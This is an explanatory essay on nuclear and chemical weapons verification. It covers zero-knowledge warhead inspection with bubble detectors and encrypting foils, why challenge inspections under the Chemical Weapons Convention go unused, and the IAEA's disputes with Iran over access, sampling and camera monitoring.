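In a warhead inspection, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A generator fires them through a closed container at an array of detectors. The number that reach each detector depends on the materials in their path, so the array would normally record something like an X-ray picture of the warhead.

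The detectors are tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets of overheated liquid. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. Anyone can count the bubbles from a photograph, and the tube has no electronics to tamper with. The bubbles also stay in place, so a tube exposed twice shows the total from both exposures.

*Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2013) describes an inspection that uses a neutron beam and bubble detectors. The two sides first agree on N_max, the number of bubbles a detector would record with nothing in the beam. The host knows how many bubbles the reference item would produce in each detector. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference between that number and N_max. When a genuine warhead is placed in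 front of the beam, every detector ends at about N_max, so the image is blank.

If a detector has an N_max of 10,000 and the reference item lets through enough neutrons to make 6,000 bubbles, the host preloads the detector with 4,000. Neutrons arrive at random, so the total varies between measurements. Its standard deviation is the square root of the average, or 100 for an average of 10,000.

| Item in the beam | Preload | Added by the item | Average total | Distance from 10,000 |
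|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference item or genuine warhead | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Substitute | 4,000 | 5,400 | 9,400 | 6 standard deviations too low |
| Substitute, with a preload made for it | 4,600 | 5,400 | 10,000 | None |
| Reference item, with the substitute's preload | 4,600 | 6,000 | 10,600 | 6 standard deviations too high |

The substitute in the second row fails because a genuine warhead would almost never miss by six standard deviations. But in the third row, the host cheats successfully by preparing a detector to suit the fake.

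To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at the last moment which to use on the reference item and which on the item under test. If one set suits the reference and the other suits the fake, the inspectors have a 50% chance of pairing them the wrong way round and getting the totals in the second and fourth rows. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 95% after five rounds. The exact chance of catching the host by then is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

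The host could instead preload both sets with 4,300, halfway between the two. The reference item would then give 10,300 and the fake 9,700. Each count is three standard deviations from the expected value in one detector, and the same error across many detectors would be obvious.

The preload must also vary at random. If the host put exactly 4,000 bubbles in the detector every time, only the 6,000 from the warhead would vary. The totals would still average 10,000, but their standard deviation would be about 77, the square root of 6,000, instead of 100. After 200 measurements, an inspector could estimate the secret count to within about 10% from the scatter alone. If the host preloads the detector with neutrons that also arrive at random, the variations in the preload and the warhead count combine to give a standard deviation of 100 whatever the warhead contains.

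### The neutron tests

Early evidence came from computer simulations. In their 2013 paper, Glaser, Barak and Goldston modelled the British Test Object, a set of nested rings that includes 7.75 kg of tungsten, and simulated a fake by replacing the tungsten with lead. With N_max at 1,000 and a test that wrongly failed 5% of genuine items, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch more than 99% of the fakes.

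*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports the Princeton group's test of the method on real objects. The group used an arrangement of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes as the "warhead", hid it under a metal cover and placed seven preloaded detectors behind it. Each exposure lasted about four minutes, and they added up ten to reach an N_max of 1,191. They then tested an identical arrangement and four altered ones.

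| Arrangement under the cover | Chance that an identical item would differ from N_max at least this much |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47% |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | Less than one in a quadrillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than one in a quadrillion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than one in a quadrillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The identical item passed easily, and the first three fakes failed by a wide margin. The result for the last fake is less convincing, because a rule that rejected items only below 1% would have passed it. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such small changes.

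The experiment was also not yet perfectly zero-knowledge. The expected scatter depended slightly on the reference item, because the host had calculated the preloads from only ten measurements of it. By taking more measurements, the host could make this leak as small as it wanted.

Philippe and colleagues also calculated how well the inspectors' choice would deter a larger fraud. Suppose only one of ten items, the reference, is real, and the host has prepared one set of detectors for it and nine sets for the fakes. The inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of giving the reference its own set, and would then notice nothing. Otherwise the sets are mismatched, and if the measurement misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second independent round would cut this to about 4%.

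The tests used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. These limits matter because the fast neutrons used are poor at telling apart materials that block neutrons equally well, including different isotopes of the same element. Glaser and Goldston therefore simulated slower neutrons, which could distinguish a sphere of weapons-grade plutonium (93.7% plutonium-239) from one with less plutonium-239 (81.2%).

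### What a failed test reveals

The host's secret is safe only if the test succeeds. In the worked example, if a fault kept the beam from switching on, the detector would stay at 4,000. Inspectors could subtract this from 10,000 to learn the real warhead's count.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues warn in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that smaller errors would also leak information. If the warhead stood slightly out of position, the edges of its parts would show up as lines of high and low counts. Even an error too small to notice in one inspection could build up into a picture over many. Inspectors will also want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trust it, but a rejection would expose part of the preload.

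For a dishonest host, the leak is a useful deterrent. For an honest one it is a good reason to refuse the test, so the method needs a safe way to fail. Several remedies exist:

- The host can mix up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. Inspectors can still see whether any total is wrong, but they don't know which part of the warhead it came from. Marleau and colleagues caution that the spread of the totals might still reveal something.
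- Both sides can photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host examines the detectors in private, and if they are blank it releases them to the inspectors, who compare them with the photographs. Glaser and Goldston proposed this to stop the host from altering the evidence during its private check.
- Inspectors can use detectors that are hard to copy. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a detector that responds to laser light in its own characteristic way. Inspectors record some of these responses in advance and later ask the host to reproduce a random selection, which shows whether anyone has swapped or altered the detector.

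A host that can screen the results can also withhold a bad one. Marleau and colleagues think this would undermine much of the benefit of letting inspectors choose the detectors. The two sides would probably have to agree that a withheld result counts as a failure and leads to another test.

The panel's other practical objection was that the reference warhead must be available at every inspection, whereas making a stored template requires it only once. The two sides would have to keep a real warhead under seals and cameras for years to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that it is still the same object. The panel still thought the inspectors' last-minute choice was valuable in itself, and the same approach would work with other kinds of detector.

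### Encrypting the measurement with a foil

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed instead letting inspectors see a measurement that the host had scrambled with a piece of metal.

The method relies on nuclear resonance fluorescence. Each isotope absorbs high-energy X-rays at its own particular energies and then gives off X-rays that a detector can recognise. The steps are:

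1. A beam of X-rays passes through the warhead, which absorbs some of the rays at the energies that match its isotopes.
2. The remaining rays hit a foil containing the same isotopes, in amounts known only to the host.
3. The foil gives off X-rays, and shielded detectors that cannot see the warhead count them.

Suppose a foil would give 1,000 counts at one of these energies with nothing in the way, and the warhead lets through 30% of the rays. The inspectors see 300 counts. They would also see 300 if the foil gave 600 counts and the warhead let through 50%, so they cannot tell from the count alone what is in the warhead. If the same foil gives 400 counts behind another item, the two items do not match. The foil can stay under joint custody between measurements so that nobody changes it.

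The 2016 results came from simulations. Danagoulian reports that replacing the weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 produced a difference of 107 standard errors, and replacing it with a lower grade of plutonium produced 14.6.

Vavrek and colleagues then built the apparatus and published the results in 2018. In place of a warhead, they used a few millimetres of depleted uranium between plastic sheets that represented explosives. For the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area. They suggest setting the alarm threshold at a difference of three to five standard errors.

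| Object compared with the uranium original | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|
| The same uranium object, measured the next day | 1.7 |
| Lead in place of all the uranium, two measurements | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| Thicker object, lead in place of all the uranium | 10.7 |
| Thicker object, lead in place of half the uranium | 4.6 |

The test caught every fake and passed the genuine object at a threshold of three, but it would have missed the half-lead fake at a threshold of five. Testing each object took about an hour.

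Measuring a real warhead with the laboratory's equipment could take thousands of times longer, because published warhead models are several times thicker than these objects and the signals from uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those from uranium-238. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million, with a far stronger beam and ten times as many detectors, could check a uranium weapon from one angle in 15 to 20 minutes. The most difficult plutonium design would take about five hours.

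The tests did not include a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape. The plan for catching such a fake is to measure each warhead from random angles, because it is difficult to build one that looks right from all of them.

The MIT method identifies materials better than Princeton's fast neutrons do, but it gives inspectors more data to analyse. They see a whole spectrum, in which uranium produces several peaks. Each peak provides another equation relating the warhead to the foil, so an inspector might gather enough equations to solve for both. To prevent this, the host can add plates of the same materials, of secret thickness, between the beam source and the warhead. An inspector who solved the equations would then learn only the combined thickness of the warhead and the plates, which is an upper limit for the warhead. The plates would weaken the beam, and Vavrek and colleagues left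 them out of their experiment. They also say that what the rest of the spectrum might reveal still needs study.

### Work since 2018

MIT researchers also adapted the idea to neutrons, relying on the same absorption effect as Kowitt and colleagues' analog circuit. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) reported simulations in which the neutron version readily detected fakes and revealed nothing about the weapon's materials or shape. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reported a laboratory demonstration with a simple encrypting filter and a single-pixel detector. The detector records no image, so inspectors compare the shapes of two items by measuring both from the same random angles.

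*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes having a neural network judge the measurements while they are still encrypted. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) takes up the MIT foil concept and studies how to reconstruct an object from single-pixel measurements, which bears directly on how much a determined inspector could recover.

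The methods still need a trial on real weapon parts, even if the mathematics improves. The Princeton cubes and the MIT plates were simple, unclassified objects, and university researchers cannot get hold of warheads. Vavrek and colleagues therefore want the American weapons laboratories, and possibly the Russian ones, to test the methods on weapons materials in realistic, classified shapes.

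## Why are the strongest inspection rights so rarely used?

The OPCW confirmed in July 2025 that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, the Convention's formal procedure after a reported attack. No request for either had become public by early December 2026. The IAEA has been almost as reluctant to use special inspections, its nearest equivalent to challenge inspections.

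### The IAEA's two attempts

In 1992 the IAEA carried out a special inspection in Romania after the new government asked it to look into secret work done under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Inspectors learned that scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1985 without declaring it.

North Korea is the only state on which the IAEA has tried to impose a special inspection. The country refused in early 1993, announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made earlier.

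The crisis eased that October, when North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The IAEA's demand had helped to bring about the freeze, which lasted eight years. But the deal put off any inspection of the suspected waste stores until much of the reactor construction was complete. Construction never got that far, and inspectors never got their samples. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

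The IAEA could also have demanded a special inspection in Syria. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour that looked like an unfinished reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then refused further access. The IAEA relied on satellite images and samples from that visit, and its Board found Syria in breach in June 2011. The agency never demanded a special inspection, though Syria would probably have refused one.

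### What governments did about Iran, Syria and Ukraine

In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of still making chemical weapons and holding several thousand tons of agent. Iran denied breaking the Convention. The United States never requested a challenge inspection, although John Bolton, a senior American official, said in January 2002 that such inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve doubts. Instead, it publishes its own reviews of other members' compliance, which the U.S. State Department (2024) says draw partly on intelligence.

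After the chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, the OPCW sent its fact-finding mission, a team created in 2014 to establish whether attacks in Syria had involved toxic chemicals. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. Before it could enter Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons.

One target was the Barzah research centre near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited it in November 2017 and found no listed chemicals and nothing inconsistent with the Convention. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that governments confident enough to bomb the site should have requested a challenge inspection instead. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less time to prepare. Syria had more than five weeks' warning of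 the first Barzah inspection, partly because it postponed the visit, and the inspectors did not see every area.

The OPCW already had wide rights in Syria. A 2013 Security Council resolution required Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site, and the OPCW's Executive Council had ordered two inspections a year at Barzah. A government that delayed those inspections could have delayed a challenge inspection too. In July 2020 the Council called for inspections at two more sites. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, reports that seven months later Syria had still not let the inspectors in.

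The main allegation in Ukraine is that Russian troops use riot-control agents such as tear gas, which the Convention allows for policing but bans as a method of warfare. In October 2023 seven members, including the United States, formally asked Russia to explain, and Russia denied the allegations, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2024). The OPCW had called the early accusations from both sides "insufficiently substantiated", according to Hit 96.7's *Ukraine urges investigation into alleged Russian chemical weapons use*.

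Ukraine then invited the OPCW for technical assistance visits, in which OPCW staff help a member gather and test evidence on its own territory. After one visit, the OPCW confirmed in a November 2024 report that there was tear gas in a grenade and in soil from the front line, but it did not determine whether anyone had used the gas as a weapon. By March 2026 the OPCW had confirmed riot-control agents on Ukrainian positions in three such reports, and Germany (2026) urged it to identify the perpetrators officially.

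RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* explains why a challenge inspection was nearly impossible. Ukraine cannot request one on its own territory, although another member state apparently could. Inspectors at the front would need a ceasefire and the support of both armies. Whoever had used the gas would probably try to destroy the evidence before they arrived. An inspection inside Russia would not help much, because Russia can legally keep tear gas for its police.

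Sputnik's *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia was talking with the OPCW about getting a technical assistance visit of its own, to look into its claims that Ukraine uses toxic chemicals.

The options compare as follows:

| Procedure | Who starts it | Where inspectors can go | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | Any member | Nowhere | Several times, including to Russia |
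| Technical assistance visit | A member that wants help | That member's territory | Ukraine, among others |
| Fact-finding mission | The OPCW's Director-General | Sites of reported attacks in Syria | Many times since 2014 |
| Investigation of alleged use | A member that says it was attacked | Areas the attack may have affected | Never |
| Challenge inspection | Any other member | Any site in the accused state | Never |

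Governments have mostly chosen procedures that the host welcomes or that keep inspectors out of the accused state's laboratories and depots. These procedures can establish that somebody used a chemical, but they are much less likely to show who made it.

### Why not ask?

A government that requests a challenge inspection has to give the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its sources. In the imaginary case at Tucker's 2002 workshop, the evidence came from an American doctor who had talked to a factory worker, an intercepted telephone call between two plant managers, and infrared images of work at night. Even a short summary might prompt the accused government to look for the worker and stop using the telephone. Tucker suggested that such worries may explain American restraint over Iran.

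They explain much less about Syria. Victims had posted thousands of videos of attacks, and the three governments revealed which buildings they suspected by bombing them.

Another risk is that inspectors find nothing. Laura Holgate, a former American official, warned that a fruitless mission to Syria would help Russia discredit the OPCW. The same risk arose after February 2026, when five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died in prison from a rare toxin. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, says in Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* that the poison probably came from an ordinary laboratory, where staff could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. The five governments sent Russia written questions instead of requesting an inspection.

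Suppose a government is 80% sure that a laboratory is making nerve agent, but thinks inspectors would have only a 40% chance of finding proof if it is. The overall chance of finding proof is then 32% (0.8 × 0.4), which leaves a 68% chance of finding none. A clean result should lower the government's estimate only to about 71% (0.8 × 0.6 / 0.68), but the accused state will call it an acquittal. If the 40% figure were 90% instead, the chance of a clean result would fall to 28%, and such a result would be a good reason to believe the accused state.

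How long evidence lasts depends on the chemical. Investigators found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it, whereas chlorine disperses quickly. The fear that an inspection will find nothing therefore makes more sense for chlorine, or for a small laboratory, than for a nerve agent factory.

The accused state may also retaliate with a counter-request. Cuba had accused the United States of breaking the Convention at its Guantanamo Bay base, so Washington could easily imagine receiving one. Greengarden suggests that several governments make the original request together, and predicts that the Executive Council would stop a groundless counter-request as frivolous. This seems optimistic, because stopping any request takes the votes of three quarters of the Council.

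That rule also makes it hard for a state's allies to shield it from an inspection. Greengarden counts twelve Council members, including the United States, that would probably have supported a challenge inspection in Syria in 2018, enough for it to go ahead. China, Iran and Russia could still have delayed it by arguing, as they have before, that a government must exhaust consultations first. The EU disagrees, and the drafting history supports its view, since negotiators replaced a duty to consult ("shall") with advice to consult "whenever possible".

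Powerful allies can do more to protect a state after an inspection than before it. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks. Russia could also veto binding penalties in the Security Council, including any against itself.

There is less evidence that managed access discourages governments from using these rights. Tucker thought that inspectors were more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies than filled munitions. Covers and closed rooms would give an accused state more innocent explanations for such a pattern. That would lower the 40% chance of finding proof in the example above, so managed access probably adds to governments' fear of a clean result.

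None of these reasons seems sufficient alone, and governments may also doubt that proof would change much. The OPCW confirmed that attackers had used Novichok nerve agents against Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020. In October 2021, 45 members gave Russia ten days to answer questions about the Navalny case (Quinn, 2021). If Russia stalled, any member could demand further answers and, after 60 days, ask for a special conference of all members (Meier and Kelle, 2021). Three years later, RUSI said the world was still waiting for a credible reply.

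### Does an unused right still deter?

The Convention's negotiators meant challenge inspections to deter secret weapons programmes as well as detect them. The right to request an inspection can deter governments even if no one uses it, as long as they believe others would. By 2002, some officials and analysts worried that challenge inspections would lose their credibility unless someone requested one soon. Masterson thinks the lack of any precedent may have persuaded the Assad government in Syria that it could keep and use chemical weapons at little risk.

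Discoveries since Assad's fall support this view. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, reports that those made in May 2026 included intact munitions, ingredients for chemical weapons and production equipment at sites the old government had never disclosed. On 15 June the new authorities added facilities, munitions and storage sites to Syria's declaration. Ordinary questioning had achieved more than the inspection right, which went unused. Syria had amended its original declaration 20 times by October 2024, while OPCW experts were pursuing gaps in it.

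The right did not deter Syria, but it may have deterred other governments. A government that dropped its plans for a secret weapon would leave inspectors nothing to find. We can't tell from the lack of requests whether the right deters cheating, because there would be no requests if it worked perfectly or if governments ignored it.

The files and former staff of weapons programmes could provide better evidence. The right had some effect if planners kept a workshop small or rejected a site because inspectors might arrive at 12 hours' notice, and probably had none if they worried only about satellites and air strikes. Syria may soon provide such evidence, because the searches there also turned up extensive programme documents. In August 2025, experts from Assad's programme told the OPCW about undeclared items, which its staff went to see in early 2026.

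The first challenge inspection would also help show whether the right had deterred cheating while it went unused. If several states corrected their declarations soon afterward, it had probably not worried them much before. Until then, it seems plausible that the right deters governments with a reputation to lose, but much less likely that it deters a government that is fighting for survival and has an ally with a veto in the UN Security Council.

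### Could a measurement replace the accuser?

Several of these problems arise because a government has to make an accusation. One proposal is to let measurements trigger inspections instead. The two sides would agree in advance which readings would bring inspectors, so no government would have to request a visit, reveal intelligence or fear retaliation. The visit would also be less insulting to the host. Goldston and colleagues' plan for centrifuge plants, in which an unusual signal prompts an unannounced visit, is a small version of this.

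Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, members could support a request for an inspection with data from a worldwide network of stations that records tremors, sounds and radioactive traces. But a government would still have to make the request, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it.

The main difficulty with automatic triggers is false alarms. Suppose 200 chemical plants each have a monitor that takes one reading a day and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 readings. Inspectors would face 200 × 365 × 0.001, or 73, false alarms a year. If one plant a year cheated and its monitor caught it, only one alarm in 74 would be genuine. The OPCW could not send a large team every five days, and hosts would soon stop cooperating.

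Requiring two independent monitors to agree would cut false alarms to about one every 14 years. However, if each monitor would catch 80% of real cheating, the pair would catch only 64%. The monitors also might not be independent, since a power cut or a chemical spill could set off both.

Inspectors could instead respond in stages, first asking the operator for an explanation, then checking camera images, and visiting only if the reading still made no sense. This would filter out most mistakes but would warn a guilty host. A host could also set off harmless alarms on purpose until inspectors stopped taking them seriously.

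Automatic triggers also need instruments, and a state would not install them at a laboratory it was hiding. A satellite image or an air sample from outside might look suspicious, but a government would still have to make the accusation unless governments had agreed beforehand which findings would trigger an inspection.

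## What happened when Iran restricted access?

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. Since 2002 the IAEA has been increasingly concerned that parts of Iran's nuclear programme had a military purpose, and the two sides have argued over which buildings inspectors may enter, who may take samples and who keeps the camera recordings.

### The building at Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex south-east of Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iranian scientists had used an explosion chamber there to test part of a bomb design. In such a test, explosives go off around a mock bomb core, and instruments record whether the shock squeezes it evenly. The core need not contain nuclear material, so a safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material, gives inspectors only a weak claim to see the chamber.

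In 2005 Iran voluntarily let inspectors into Parchin. In January they could choose one of four areas, and they visited five buildings in it. They returned in November to see other buildings. They took samples, found no nuclear material and saw nothing unusual. The agency did not yet know about the building that later became important, so none of the four areas included it, and visiting all four would not have helped.

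Other governments later gave the agency satellite images and other information about a large cylinder that Iran had installed at Parchin in 2000 and then enclosed in a building. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the cylinder matched the design of a chamber that could contain the blast from 70 kg of explosives. In February 2012 the agency asked to see the building.

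Iran had stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2006, so the agency could not request complementary access. It could instead cite a 2010 Security Council resolution that required Iran to provide access "without delay" to every site, person and document the agency requested. Iran rejected the intelligence as fabricated and wanted to agree first on how the whole investigation would proceed. The two sides held ten rounds of talks on this between January 2012 and May 2013 without reaching an agreement.

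Meanwhile, satellite images showed that Iran was changing the site. Workers shrouded the building, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Workers also demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

### Who took the samples?

Iran gave way in July 2015, when it concluded a nuclear deal with six world powers and signed a separate "road-map" with the IAEA for settling questions about its past work. Under a confidential arrangement for Parchin, Iranian technicians took samples by wiping surfaces while the agency supervised. On 20 September, after the sampling, Director General Yukiya Amano and the agency's head of safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, walked through the building, which the agency had taken 43 months to enter.

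The Washington Times (2015) reports that, according to diplomats, Iran had insisted on taking the swipe samples itself as a condition of any inspection. Accounts differ on where the inspectors were. *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site* (The Jordan Times) quotes a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation as saying that Iranian experts had worked "in the absence of IAEA inspectors". *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* (Lincoln Daily News) reports that Western diplomats had described a plan for agency experts to watch on site at Parchin.

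In the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, Olli Heinonen, who had held Varjoranta's job until 2010, called the arrangement a troubling precedent. It was unclear whether inspectors had watched live video or had only received files afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015) reports that Heinonen knew of no comparable case involving a country under investigation for possible weapons work.

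The agency replied that it had previously let states' own staff take samples more than 40 times. Varjoranta said that at Parchin the agency had agreed to the sampling points and monitored the process with GPS tracking, video and still cameras. In *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, Amano vouched for the authenticity of the samples.

*How the AP Got the Iran Inspections Story Wrong* (Rofer, 2015) explains how inspectors can supervise sampling by the host's technicians. Rofer, who spent 35 years at Los Alamos, imagines both sides buying sealed memory cards and a small, unusual toy together. They load and seal the cameras together, and the toy has to appear in every picture. The inspectors wait as near as the host allows, follow the video and location data, and check the seals when the technicians return. Rofer argues that it does not matter who takes the samples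 if the inspectors write the sampling plan and keep custody of the samples.

This is a good answer to the worry that Iran swapped the samples. It is less convincing on whether the samples came from the right places, because a person in the room can notice things that a camera operator does not film. When Amano and Varjoranta went in, they saw a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. An inspector might well have wanted to sample both, but the technicians had already finished sampling.

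### What the samples could show

Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The laboratories found no explosives or ingredients that would have supported this claim. They did find two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The agency considered two particles too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. New satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had stood at the site in the summer of 2000. The cylinder was not in the building by 2015.

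The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, but it did not conclude that Iran had tested bomb parts there. It said Iran's work on the site had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

Rofer had said before the sampling that a clean result could mean either that Iran had run no tests or that it had cleaned up well. The same problem weakens the sampling evidence against Iran's account, since a renovation that removed traces of tests might also have removed traces of stored chemicals. The satellite images are therefore probably better evidence than the samples.

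The agency still reached a broader judgement using documents, interviews and information from other governments. It found that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive, and that some work continued later without coordination. The Board closed its investigation in December 2015.

Inspectors had waited years to sample the building at Parchin. More evidence about the site came later, from files that Israel seized in Tehran. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2018) used Iranian documents and photographs from those files in *New Information about the Parchin Site*, and concluded that the site had been involved in explosives tests related to nuclear weapons before 2004.

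### The 24-day limit

The 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran resumed applying the Additional Protocol, though provisionally, without ratifying it. Iran also accepted checks that the protocol does not require, including continuous monitoring of the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

The deal set a timetable for disputes over undeclared sites:

1. The IAEA explains its concern, and Iran can offer access or another way to settle it.
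2. If the concern remains 14 days after the request for access, a commission of the deal's eight participants has 7 days to advise on what Iran should do. Five votes are enough.
3. Iran has 3 days to do it.

The participants were Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, so the five Western members could outvote the other three. This arrangement improved on Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, which does not name anyone to settle a dispute over managed access.

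Critics objected that 24 days gave Iran time to hide evidence. The objection is fair for computers or a few small machines, which staff can drive away in an afternoon. Uranium dust is harder to remove, and satellite images would probably show a rushed demolition. The 24 days is also much shorter than the 43-month wait at Parchin.

The voting rule became much weaker when the United States left the deal in 2018, because the remaining Western members had only four votes. In January 2020 the IAEA used the Additional Protocol to request access to two undeclared places. Iran refused, arguing that the requests rested on the files Israel had seized. Iran let inspectors in that August and September, after the Board formally called on it to cooperate. Despite the delay, samples from both places contained man-made uranium particles. In 2023 the agency said it had no further questions about the particles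 at one of the places, Marivan, after Iran gave a possible explanation for them. Iran has never satisfied the agency about the other place, Varamin.

### Recordings that Iran kept

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, as a law passed by its parliament required. Iran wanted the United States to lift the sanctions it had reimposed. The IAEA kept its rights under the safeguards agreement, but it lost complementary access and could no longer monitor centrifuge production.

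Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires a state to give the IAEA a new plant's design as soon as it decides to build the plant. Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, records that Iran had already withdrawn from the rule in 2007. Iran went back to the older 180-day deadline that had let Iraq build plants in secret. The IAEA says a state cannot drop the rule on its own.

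The agency's new Director General, Rafael Grossi, negotiated a temporary understanding to keep the cameras recording for three months while Iran held the recordings. If the United States lifted sanctions within that time, the agency would get the recordings. If not, Iran would erase them. Iran and the agency later extended the understanding by a month. When the memory cards were nearly full, the two sides agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the cards. The used cards would stay in Iran under both sides' seals, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran agrees to continued surveillance of nuclear sites*.

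This was a clever way to gain time, because it preserved evidence without requiring Iran to reveal it yet. But Iran alone could decide when to release the recordings, and inspectors could not tell from outside whether a camera had worked. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj damaged several cameras. Iran blamed Israel, said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, and did not let the agency replace them until December.

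In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran over the unexplained uranium particles, and Iran responded by removing 27 cameras. It left the cameras that its safeguards agreement required. Inspectors could therefore still check declared uranium at the enrichment plants, but they no longer had even sealed recordings of centrifuge production.

### Why new cameras do not close an old gap

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record that keeps earlier measurements valid. An inspector who weighs a uranium cylinder and seals it does not need to reweigh it a month later if the seal is intact and camera footage shows nobody has touched it. If the record breaks, the inspector has to measure again.

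Inspectors can restore the record for a cylinder that is still there by measuring it again. This works much less well for centrifuges, because inspectors can count only the machines that the host shows them.

Suppose inspectors have counted 1,000 centrifuge rotors when the cameras stop. The workshop can make 60 a month. The cameras restart ten months later, and Iran shows the inspectors 1,200 rotors. The workshop could have made as many as 600 in the meantime, for a total of 1,600, so up to 400 could be hidden elsewhere.

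| Time | Rotors inspectors can count | Most that could exist |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras stop | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cameras return after ten months | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| One year later, after the workshop makes 500 on camera | 1,700 | 2,100 |

The new cameras work perfectly, but the gap is still 400 rotors, enough for about two cascades of the size Iran has used. Inspectors could narrow the gap with production records, purchases of raw materials and interviews with staff, but the host supplies most of this evidence. Handing over the sealed recordings would help only with the period before June 2022.

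In March 2023 Iran agreed to allow more monitoring, and the agency reinstalled some cameras that May. Grossi told the Board that by then the agency had been unable to monitor centrifuge production and stocks for two years. In a statement quoted by the International Crisis Group, he said further monitoring would let the agency begin to establish a "new baseline". Such a baseline is an estimate with a margin of error that may never disappear.

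### The rejected inspectors

Inspectors could still make discoveries at declared plants. On an unannounced visit to the Fordow enrichment plant in January 2023, they noticed that Iran had connected two cascades in a way it had not declared. Samples they took there the next day contained particles enriched to almost 84%.

That September, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Grossi said they were about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran and included enrichment specialists. Iran said it was responding to political misuse of the Board by the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

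Iran had a legal right to reject individual inspectors, as every state with a safeguards agreement does, and inspections continued. But the agency had to rely more on people with less experience of Iran's plants. Nobody can measure how much this weakened inspections, but inspectors need to know what the pipes at Fordow should look like to notice that one has changed.

### From the June 2025 strikes to the Cairo arrangement

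On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. If the whole stockpile was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's 25 kg benchmark for highly enriched uranium.

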